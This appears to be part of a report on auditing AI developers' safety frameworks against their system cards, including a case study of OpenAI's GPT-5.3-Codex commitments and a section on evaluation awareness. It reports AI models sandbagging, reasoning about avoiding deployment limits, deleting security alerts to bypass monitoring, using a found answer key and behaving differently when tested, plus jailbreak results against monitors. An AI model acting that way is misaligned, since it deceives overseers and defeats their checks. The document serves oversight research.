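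SaferAI's percentages measure a company against a list of good practices, whereas link coverage measures it against its own promises. A company that made three modest promises and fully traced all of them would score 100% on the trace matrix and close to nothing with SaferAI. A company with an ambitious framework that it ignored could do well with SaferAI and badly on the matrix. Readers shouldn't rely on a trace matrix alone, because a company can score well on it by promising little.

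SaferAI also judged only the text. Its first assessment, in 2024, had included system cards and research papers, but it dropped them because they describe a single moment, vary a lot in detail and favour companies that publish more. Dropping them makes sense for a fair ranking, but it excludes the documents in which an auditor would find the tests. The effect on the results can be large. SaferAI scored Meta's framework at 21% and Google DeepMind's at 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also considered other safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI warns that companies may not follow through. It also warns that it cannot tell a well-designed process from a badly designed one, so a company could earn points for a capability threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch anything.

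The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety frameworks, using SaferAI's indicators, and separately grades the testing they have actually done. Framework grades ranged from B- for Anthropic and C+ for OpenAI down to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. Because the two parts are graded separately, a reader can learn that a company has a decent framework and runs decent tests, but not whether those tests are the ones in the framework. Grades are also hard to trace to particular promises, because the expert reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

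The Future of Life Institute's comparison of an earlier set of frameworks comes closer to a trace matrix. It set five companies' 2025 frameworks beside the relevant parts of the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The institute found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks did not clearly map risk levels to specific tests or numerical thresholds. xAI's framework contained numerical thresholds, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but didn't connect them to any particular safeguard. The institute made these observations in prose, company by company, and did not count how many commitments they affected. The 2026 index adds state laws from California, New York and Illinois to the comparison, but only as background for the reviewers.

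METR's template is more systematic about the link to the law. A key marks which passages derive from the EU Code or the AI Act, which from California's Senate Bill 53, and which from neither. This backward traceability would show a company which passages to revisit if a law changed. The template can't show forward traceability to test results, because its developer is imaginary and has no models to test. METR also cautions that it does not believe the template reduces risk to an acceptable level, so a company could copy every marked passage and still have a weak framework.

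Samadi's audit scores the document behind a single safety claim in eight categories, including the evidence, the threshold, the safeguards and who made the decision. Each category gets 0 to 4 points, and the weighted total is out of 100. A separate confidence label of high, medium or low records how much of the evidence is open to inspection, so that readers don't mistake a well-organised document for a well-supported one. In a worked example, OpenAI's promise to publish information about its test results scores 61, with medium confidence.

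The 61 in that example measures only how well OpenAI worded the promise and the framework around it. To find out whether OpenAI went on to publish the information, the auditor would have to read the system cards. The method also has no rule for choosing which claims to audit. Without a complete list of claims, there is no total to compare the audited claims against, and an auditor could pick only the good ones or only the bad ones. The method is one person's proposal with a single worked score, so nobody yet knows whether two people using it would agree.

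### Can language models find the links?

Comparing a long framework with an even longer system card twice is tedious, and developers publish new versions of both several times a year. Software engineers have tried to automate this kind of work for decades. Early programs matched words, later ones used neural networks to match meanings, and recent ones use language models to check whether two passages belong together.

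Researchers judge the results by precision, the share of proposed links that are correct, and recall, the share of all correct links that the program found. Suppose there are 14 correct links between a framework and its system card, and a program proposes 20 links, of which 12 are correct. Its precision is 60% (12 of 20) and its recall is 86% (12 of 14).

In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) tested eight language models and refined their prompts over several rounds. Two of the tasks resemble parts of a framework audit. Their method linked a healthcare program's requirements to its tests with 58% precision and 93% recall, and linked requirements to regulations with 41% precision and 84% recall. They concluded that people still need to review the output.

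Small changes in the prompt affected the results a lot. Asking one model whether a design "directly" fulfils a requirement, rather than just whether it fulfils it, raised precision from 38% to 49% with no loss of recall. But a smaller model, given a prompt containing the same word, rejected almost every link and found only 6% of the true ones. An auditor who used a model would have to publish the exact prompt along with the results.

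Legal text is probably the closest analogue to a safety framework, because both use general language that rarely matches engineers' vocabulary. *Classifier or Prompt* (Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on linking software requirements to 26 provisions of the EU's data protection law. It found 84% of the true links, but only 29% of the links it proposed were correct. That can still save time, since a person would check two or three provisions per requirement instead of all 26. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on US health privacy rules found 67% of the true links in similar documents but only 15% in the European ones. A tool that works on one company's framework may therefore fail on another's.

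The errors in that study would be especially harmful in a trace audit. The study's prompt made GPT-4o name at least one provision for every requirement, including requirements that had no true link. An auditor of a safety framework most needs to find the commitments that have no test. If the model must always propose a link, it would give those commitments a plausible match, and the matrix would show them as tested. The prompt should allow "no link" as an answer, and a person should check every link the model proposes.

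Models can also reject too many valid links. *TVR* (2025), a study of requirements from the car industry, tested several models on checking existing links, using simple instructions and no examples. Mistral Large accepted fewer than 1% of the valid links. It looked very good at catching invalid links only because it rejected nearly every link.

A model might also help grade whether a document supports a claim. Marino and colleagues compared ten models with the median of their three legal readers. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 extracts. But o3 mini gave a more favourable score than the readers on 54% of the extracts and a less favourable one on under 2%. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its leniency but made its scores less accurate overall. A language model wrote each fictional extract to address a single article, so the extracts were tidier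 than a real system card.

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. Current models are far more capable and would very likely do better, but better models won't remove two of the difficulties. The first is that nobody has a complete set of correct links to compare the answers with. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports how many of a model's top five suggestions were correct but gives no recall, because no complete list of true links existed for the documents. Safety frameworks have no such list either, so two people would have to build at least one full matrix by hand before anyone could say how many links a model misses.

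The second difficulty, as *ReqToCode* (2026) points out, is that all such methods work retrospectively. Even if a model finds that a test resembles a commitment, the resemblance doesn't show whether the developer ran the test because of the commitment, or would have acted on the result.

For now, the sensible use of a model is to suggest links between commitments and evaluations, each with a quotation and page number, for two people to accept or reject. To check how far to trust the model, they can delete the section on one evaluation from a system card and run the search again. If the model still finds a test for the commitment that evaluation was meant to check, its other links need a closer look.

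## One commitment followed from text to decision

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. That triggered several commitments in its Preparedness Framework. An outsider can trace the commitment on misuse almost all the way from the text to the decision, while the commitment on misalignment led to a public argument about what OpenAI had promised.

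The baseline for both is version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), released with the model on 5 February. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it gives outsiders the model, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale deployment inside the company. It also requires strong security for the model's weights, which would make a third row. That row would contain little, because the system card covers security in only two paragraphs. They still refer to the weights behind ChatGPT agent, a product from July 2025, so OpenAI probably copied them from an older card.

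### Three skills and three tests

A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at a larger scale. It could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

Nobody can test directly whether a bottleneck has been removed, so OpenAI tested for the skills an attacker would need. It analysed past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that all of them had required the same three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. OpenAI doesn't name the attacks, so readers can't check this conclusion. It then assigned one evaluation to each skill.

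| Skill | Evaluation | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Capture-the-flag, professional level | Same as its predecessor | |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench | 90% | 87% |
| Attacks from start to finish | Cyber Range | 80% | 53% |

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model gets a Linux computer with common hacking tools and must break into a program or server to find a hidden string, the "flag". OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and scored the model on whether it would succeed at least once in 12 tries.

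CVE-Bench is a public collection of real flaws in web applications. The model has to find and exploit each flaw from the outside, without seeing the source code or a description of the flaw. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges because it had trouble getting the other six to work on its systems. It gave the model three attempts at each challenge and counted every failure, so the score reflects how reliably the model succeeds.

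Cyber Range is OpenAI's imitation of a computer network, with 15 attack scenarios. The model gets 16 tries at each scenario and passes if it succeeds at least once. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex 8. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex worked out unprompted that a server was running a modified program, found a copy of the program, reverse-engineered it and broke in. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed.

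The jump from 53% to 80% depends partly on which scenarios OpenAI included. Four of the 15 were new in this system card. Of the other 11, the new model passed 10 (91%) and its predecessor passed 8 (73%). One of the predecessor's passes is also doubtful. It came in Leaked Token, a scenario OpenAI has since patched because it contained an unintended vulnerability. The results table lists that pass under GPT-5.2-Codex, but the text below it attributes it to an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so an auditor would have to ask OpenAI which is right.

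OpenAI acknowledges that all three tests have limits. Capture-the-flag challenges follow pre-scripted attack paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and Cyber Range has no active defenders. So none of them has the hardened target that the definition of High describes. OpenAI concludes that excelling on all three is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to be High.

So a model must pass every test to be High, but passing them all doesn't prove that it is. GPT-5.3-Codex passed them all. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, and posted that this was the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. An auditor should record the system card's account, because applying safeguards when a model might be High goes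 further than waiting for proof.

### The missing pass marks

OpenAI reports that the model crossed the test threshold on all three evaluations, but it doesn't publish any of the three thresholds. The same system card does give the threshold for one of the biology tests as 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

A reader can try to infer the threshold for CVE-Bench. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High because it lacked "operational consistency", and CVE-Bench is the evaluation it lists for consistency. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. If OpenAI judged consistency on that score alone, the threshold must lie between the two. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the gap is about three successful attempts out of 102, which could easily be luck.

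OpenAI may well have used other evidence, such as the clearer improvement on Cyber Range, but a reader can't tell whether it did or when it set the thresholds. It had expected to need them, since it predicted in the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex that its models would soon cross the High threshold.

### What the outside testers found

Irregular, a security company, tested a near-final version of the model on its own challenges. OpenAI reports the scores alongside those of two earlier models that it had not treated as High.

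| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

The new model did not beat GPT-5.2 Thinking in any category. It also completed no scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the model "materially similar" to the two older ones and describes the High label as a conservative choice. The comparison is a little unfair because Irregular ran the new model in OpenAI's Codex software and the others in its own software. Even so, these results alone would not have singled out GPT-5.3-Codex as the model that needed new safeguards.

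The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was more impressed. Its experts used the model to look for unknown bugs in real software, and the model was still finding new ones after tens of hours of work.

This disagreement barely weakens the row on misuse. If OpenAI was wrong to treat the model as High, it erred on the side of caution by applying safeguards it wasn't strictly required to apply.

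### Safeguards against misuse, and who approved them

OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests. It also built a monitor in which a fast classifier flags conversations about cybersecurity and a slower reasoning model checks whether they are dangerous. OpenAI can then send risky requests to a weaker model or suspend the account. Customers who often use the riskier abilities must verify their identity.

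The framework requires OpenAI to measure how well each safeguard works and to set a threshold for that too. The published results are mixed:

- On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning monitor caught 78% of the dangerous prompts from users and 89% of the dangerous responses.
- Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that reliably get past the monitor on any prohibited request. They found six complete ones and 14 partial ones.
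- The UK AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, it worked on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests.

OpenAI decided that the hired testers' jailbreaks were "not blocking", partly because it had other layers of protection, and promised to fix them. The decision may be right, but OpenAI doesn't say how many jailbreaks would have been too many. The only threshold it gives is for the fast classifier, which it set to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. The hired testers also worked with earlier models, most recently GPT-5.2-Codex, so an engineer would mark the link between their results and GPT-5.3-Codex as suspect. OpenAI acknowledges this and thinks the difference is probably small.

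The Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently. The final decision belonged to the chief executive or someone the chief executive had designated, but the system card doesn't name the person who made it.

The misuse row therefore has a public test, action and responsible party. Its test threshold is listed as "not public", so the chain is incomplete by the strict count. It is still about the best public documentation available for a cybersecurity commitment, and OpenAI could complete the chain by publishing three numbers.

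### The commitment on misalignment

The last column of the framework's table for High cyber capability lists the safeguards. For "large-scale internal deployment", OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", so that a misaligned model can't escape human control while OpenAI's staff are using it.

Five days after the release, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety promises. The group said OpenAI had treated the model as High but did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place. California's Senate Bill 53 had taken effect in January, so a breach of the framework could also mean a fine.

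OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It bases its defence on a note in the system card, where the company says it "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI says it meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for something like a cyberattack. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

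The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's risk column, next to the safeguards column. There OpenAI explains that a model with both abilities might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, and so undermine its control of every other risk. The dispute is about whether a condition in the risk column also limits the requirement in the safeguards column.

Several commentators thought it plainly did not. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and concluded that OpenAI had violated its framework. According to Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler also found the wording unambiguous.

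The best evidence in OpenAI's favor comes from a critic who wrote before the dispute began. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which AI Lab Watch published when version 2 of the framework appeared, said that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. A footnote added that the safeguards might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that "it's not clear". AI Lab Watch considered OpenAI very untrustworthy on safety, so it had no reason to invent an excuse for the company.

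Other parts of the framework also give OpenAI some support. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses the risk beside it. If that risk requires two abilities, the safeguard is arguably required only when a model has both. A separate table on long-range autonomy lists a misalignment safeguards report as a "potential response" for models that are also High in any category. That entry would be partly redundant if High cyber capability were enough on its own to require those safeguards.

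The stricter reading is still more natural, because the entry includes one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and a reader would expect it to include any others. But the entry is ambiguous enough that two careful auditors could grade this row differently.

OpenAI's timing is harder to defend. In the previous system card, it predicted that a model would soon reach High. That would have been a good time to review what High required, but OpenAI published its interpretation on the day it released the model. A trace matrix should record the note as a change made in February 2026 and keep the April 2025 wording in the baseline.

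### If High cyber capability is enough

On the stricter reading, the requirement took effect once OpenAI treated the model as High. OpenAI activated the safeguards against misuse because it had not ruled High out, so it could hardly object that the requirement applied only if the model was confirmed to be High.

The other condition, large-scale internal deployment, was very probably met. The framework doesn't define "large-scale", but OpenAI's monitoring covered all internal use of Codex through its standard software. The company also announced that the Codex team had used early versions of the model to debug the model's training and manage its deployment.

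OpenAI then had to show that it had dealt with every plausible way a misaligned model could cause severe harm. The framework's appendix lists five kinds of argument OpenAI can use, alone or in combination: that the model cannot act autonomously, that it has good values, that it reliably follows instructions, that people and monitoring systems would catch it, or that restricted access leaves it unable to do harm.

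OpenAI itself weakened the argument from monitoring. It had been monitoring its internal models for five months, but only by reviewing their actions afterwards. OpenAI said this did not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks", though it thought the monitoring gave some sign that the model had a low propensity for misalignment.

Outside evidence on the model's values was fairly reassuring but incomplete. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low but nonzero rates of covert behaviour. The model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. It was also much better at sabotaging AI research when told to, scoring 0.88 out of 1 compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such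 gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do.

OpenAI might have built a case from this material, but it didn't publish one and argued that it didn't need to have one. On the stricter reading, the public record points to a breach, because OpenAI was required to have a set of safeguards, described its main candidate as inadequate, and went ahead.

### If the model also needs long-range autonomy

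OpenAI reads the commitment as having an extra condition, which someone has to test for. OpenAI acknowledges that it does "not currently have robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy". It relied on proxies, naming only TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes command-line tasks. The spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

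Mowshowitz reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Without a threshold, nobody can say whether 77.3% is above or below the level that matters. The test also doesn't fit the definition well, since a model could do well at the command line and still be unable to plan an attack over several days or deceive the people in its way.

The rest of the evidence is mixed. Irregular found that the model consistently lost track over several stages and failed to adapt when its early assumptions proved wrong, which supports OpenAI's position. CAISI saw the model make progress for tens of hours, which counts against it, though government experts set up that work. OpenAI itself took the Cyber Range results as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy".

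In one Cyber Range scenario, the model had to break into a network without setting off too many alarms. It set off too many, and the system blocked it from finishing. The model then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that stored the alerts, deleted them and completed the task. After OpenAI closed that route, the model kept trying similar ones without success. The scenario called for evading the defences, so the result doesn't show what the model would do unasked. But the ability to get past monitoring is the concern in the framework's column on risk.

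Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI fails even on OpenAI's own reading, because a company that can't rule out an ability should assume the model has it. OpenAI followed that principle for cyber capability, where passing three imperfect tests was enough to treat the model as High. For autonomy, it had weaker tests and drew the opposite conclusion. This is inconsistent but probably not a breach, because the framework leaves such decisions to "holistic judgment" and doesn't require OpenAI to assume the model has an ability when a test is missing.

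The missing test was predictable. In April 2025, OpenAI had made long-range autonomy a "Research Category" and committed to working towards rigorous evaluations for it, but set no deadline. Ten months later, it still had none that it considered robust. As AI Lab Watch had noticed, OpenAI also promised to publish capability evaluations only for its main categories, which don't include autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, outsiders therefore have no right to see the test used to decide whether the safeguards apply.

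Here is the row on misalignment under each reading, using the grades from the trace matrix.

| | High cyber capability is enough | Long-range autonomy is also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Present: the three cyber evaluations | Partial: only proxies for autonomy |
| Test threshold | Not public | Absent for autonomy |
| Required action | Present: misalignment safeguards | Present: the same |
| Responsible party | Present | Present |
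| Did OpenAI act? | Apparently not | It didn't have to, by its own judgement |

The stricter reading makes OpenAI look worse, but it makes the commitment better because outsiders can see when it applies and whether the company kept it. Under OpenAI's reading, nobody outside the company could show a breach, and OpenAI could offer little more than its own opinion that it had complied.

The missing autonomy test matters on the stricter reading too. One of the five permitted arguments is that the model cannot act autonomously, and the framework lists evaluations of long-range autonomy as possible evidence for it. With a good test, OpenAI might have satisfied the stricter reading without adding any safeguards. In practice, the stricter reading requires OpenAI to show that the model lacks autonomy or is otherwise safe, while OpenAI's own reading requires nothing until someone shows that the model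 has autonomy.

### Wording that would have settled it

The framework lets the Safety Advisory Group decide unclear cases about whether a model is covered, but has no procedure for resolving a dispute over what a safeguard requirement means. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the question before release either. The California Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and experts raised doubts about the same safeguards again in July, according to Fortune (2026).

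A few more words in the table would have prevented the argument. If OpenAI meant the stricter version, it could have required the safeguards for any model it treats as High in cybersecurity, "whether or not the model has long-range autonomy". If it meant the narrower version, it could have moved the condition into the safeguards column by writing "if the model also has long-range autonomy" there. Either version should also define "large-scale", for example by the number of employees using the model or the systems it can reach.

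The narrower version would need one more sentence to cover the period before a good test exists: "Until we have published an evaluation and a threshold for long-range autonomy, we will assume that every model at High has it." Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to provide the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex on either reading, and would have had a strong reason to finish the test.

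## From a named risk to a test

The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was hard to settle partly because OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy. A missing test is the simplest way for the first link in a trace chain to fail. The link can also fail because the test measures something other than the risk the developer named, or because the developer ran it on a different model from the one it released.

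### Which named risks have tests

The leading developers now publish at least one test for most of the risks they name. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate groups of evaluations for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, reports a result for each of the company's five risk domains. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview lists chemical, biological and autonomy evaluations, and its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers cyber tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

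Some named risks are linked quite closely to tests. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists loss of control as a risk and divides it into three tiers. A model at the second tier can evade monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of this ability in a section called "Monitor Evasion". The link is weaker on the framework's side, because OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory and may rewrite them.

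xAI tied its safety rules to MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies. But Gallagher reports that a week after publishing the rule, xAI decided that it didn't apply to a new model because the model was designed for coding.

| Developer | Risks with a published test | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, loss of control | No tiers for manipulation, and none that mentions nuclear weapons |
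| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | One result for all four kinds of weapon |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, autonomy, cyberattacks | Cyber tests may have no commitment behind them |
| xAI | Lying, as a sign of possible loss of control | xAI exempted a coding model |

Anthropic reports its cyber evaluations under a separate heading from its findings on catastrophic risk. An auditor would have to check whether any commitment in the Responsible Scaling Policy depends on these evaluations. If none does, they are orphan tests, however useful they are.

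### Two risks OpenAI cannot fully test

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control. It has a table of tiers describing increasingly dangerous abilities for each of these risks except manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says it is still working out how to assess the risk. It could publish a score from a good manipulation test, but it hasn't defined the ability that the score would indicate.

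The nuclear gap is easier to miss because nuclear weapons belong to a category that does have tiers. OpenAI explains that much of the necessary knowledge is classified and the materials are hard to get, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Above the lowest tier, the CBRN table names only biological and chemical threats. A reader who saw "CBRN: tested" in a matrix would reasonably assume someone had tested for all four kinds of weapon, which is a good reason to give each its own row. The same applies to Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which Google DeepMind published one CBRN result without separating the four kinds.

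OpenAI's position on nuclear weapons is reasonable, since a private company can't properly test for this risk by itself. A government laboratory could run the test, and the company could record the laboratory's name and the date. An auditor would then grade the test "not public" instead of "absent".

The case for having no manipulation tiers is weaker, because Google DeepMind already tests for manipulation. It measured how effectively Gemini 3.1 Pro changed people's beliefs compared with a non-AI baseline, and the largest odds ratio was 3.6. If the baseline changed the minds of 20% of people, for example, that ratio would mean the model changed the minds of about 47%. The result was the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below Google's alert threshold, the level at which it investigates further. Changing beliefs in an experiment doesn't show that a model could swing an election, and Google calls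 this capability level exploratory too, but outsiders can at least compare the 3.6 with the next model's figure.

### What popular benchmarks cover

A developer without specialised tests might point to well-known public benchmarks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how much those benchmarks would cover. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and BBQ, a test of social bias. They then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label what each question tests, choosing from the 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice.

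| What the question tests | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 53.7% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.33% |
| Offensive cyber capability | 31 | 0.016% |
| CBRN capability | 17 | 0.009% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.003% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
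| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

MMLU supplies well over half the questions, so Prandi and colleagues also averaged the shares across the six benchmarks to give each equal weight. On that measure, 61.6% of a typical benchmark's questions tested for hallucination and 31.2% for unreliable performance. (One question can count towards several categories.)

The researchers then grouped the categories into the Code's four main risks and reported that the benchmarks gave 88.2% coverage of manipulation, 1.7% of CBRN, 0.8% of cyberattacks and 0.4% of loss of control. These figures are much less useful than the raw counts. The manipulation figure is high only because it includes questions on hallucination and bias, and getting a history question wrong isn't manipulation. Even the 0.4% for loss of control is too high. Of the 844 questions behind it, 813 were labelled as testing misalignment, and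 most of those are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

The researchers compared the model's labels with those of human experts on 597 questions. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. But the model labelled only 31 questions in the whole collection as cyber, and a sample of 597 would probably include none of them, so the check is weak evidence of how well the model recognises cyber questions. The true number could be several times higher, though it would still be tiny.

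A bigger limitation is the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues mostly picked ones that developers commonly report, and left out specialised tests such as those from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which their own survey shows OpenAI and Anthropic use. They argue that specialised testing is often confidential and so does little for public accountability. This objection has less force against the 2026 system cards, which report many such tests. The study is good evidence that popular benchmarks can't test for the most severe risks, but it doesn't show that developers have no other tests for them. An auditor who finds only an MMLU score beside a commitment on weapons should grade the test as absent.

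### From a proxy score to real harm

Specialised tests are still proxies, and drawing a conclusion about harm from a score requires several assumptions. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of a set of hard virology questions. To conclude that it could help a novice make a weapon, one has to assume that it can also advise on practical laboratory work, that the novice could follow the advice and get the materials, and that the advice adds something to what the novice could find elsewhere. The score is evidence of the model's knowledge but little evidence for these assumptions.

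The biological tests that Anthropic lists for Claude Mythos Preview differ in how closely they measure the named risk. The automated evaluations measure only what the model produces. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge what they receive. An uplift trial comes closer to the risk because it measures how much the model helps, by comparing people who have it with people who don't. Anthropic lists two of these, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. Uplift trials are slower and more expensive than automated tests, which is probably why developers rely on automated tests for routine checks.

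A low score is more conclusive than a high one, as with OpenAI's cyber tests for GPT-5.3-Codex. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses almost certainly can't guide a novice through making one. Once models do well, the developer needs other evidence to argue that the risk is still low.

That argument is often missing from the published record. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where 1 represents the human reference solution. On one task, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution cut it to 94. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below the alert threshold for accelerating or automating AI research. This may well be right, because doing well on short, clearly defined tasks is much easier than doing a researcher's job. But the model card gives neither the threshold nor the reasoning that leads from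 a score above the human reference to that conclusion.

The CBRN result contains no number. Google found that the model gives "highly accurate and actionable information" but not enough detail on critical stages to significantly help the attackers it worries about. Outsiders cannot check where Google set that threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thought these short summaries were much better than nothing but still unacceptable for a frontier model. Fortune (2025) reported that critics had made a similar complaint about the length and detail of Meta's safety report for Llama 4.

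Reporting standards could help. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, sets out what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological evaluations so that outsiders can judge how rigorous they were. The most valuable disclosure for tracing would be the result that would have changed the developer's conclusion. If Google had written, for example, that a RE-Bench average of 1.5 would have crossed the alert threshold, readers could have debated whether 1.5 was the right number.

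### When a model recognises the test

A proxy also depends on the model behaving the same way in the test as in use, which is becoming harder to assume. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. Recognising the test raised the score in this case, but a model that recognises a safety test might instead behave better than usual or hide what it can do.

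*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence of how often models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's researchers looked for internal signs that a model had recognised a test. They found them in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. In roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 said that it might be in a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that models recognise tests much more often than they say so. That is plausible, but the figures come from different tests, so they don't show how large the gap is.

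Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research are stronger evidence that a model's recognition that it is being tested affects results. The model acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they added reasoning about being tested.

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the size of this effect the evaluation differential:

ED = P(test) − P(use)

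P(test) is how often the model shows a behaviour in settings that look like tests, and P(use) is how often it does so in settings that look like ordinary use. In one invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that the rate in use is below 10%. If other evidence suggests that the differential, P(test) − P(use), is −20 percentage points, then the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, and the claim is false even though the model passed the test.

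Running the test more times doesn't solve the problem. One model might always misbehave in tests and never in ordinary use, while another misbehaves half the time in both. If a developer runs each model equally often in both settings and publishes only the average misbehavior rate, both models score 50%, and only comparing the two settings can tell them apart.

The proposed remedy is an audit called TRACE, which makes that comparison and then narrows the developer's claim to what the evidence supports.

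| Type of claim | Example | What remains if the model behaves differently in tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do something | It broke into this server | The claim holds for the conditions of the test |
| The model does something at a certain rate | It deceives users 5% of the time | At most an upper or lower bound on the rate in use |
| A rate is below a limit | It deceives users less than 10% of the time | Possibly nothing, because the rate in use may be above the limit |
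| No comparison is possible | The task exists only as a test | Undetermined until someone finds other evidence |

A model that recognises a test might hold back. If the test shows that the model has a dangerous capability, that result still holds, but a result showing that it is below a threshold might be wrong. This matters a lot for safety frameworks because developers usually rely on below-threshold results when they release models.

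Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the alert threshold for misalignment, which it assesses partly through tests of stealth and situational awareness. But the model also succeeded almost 100% of the time on three situational-awareness challenges that no other model had solved consistently. A model that is better at working out its situation is more likely to notice a test, so the improvement weakens DeepMind's finding. A narrower claim would be that the model stayed below the threshold in these tests, and that nobody has measured whether it recognised them.

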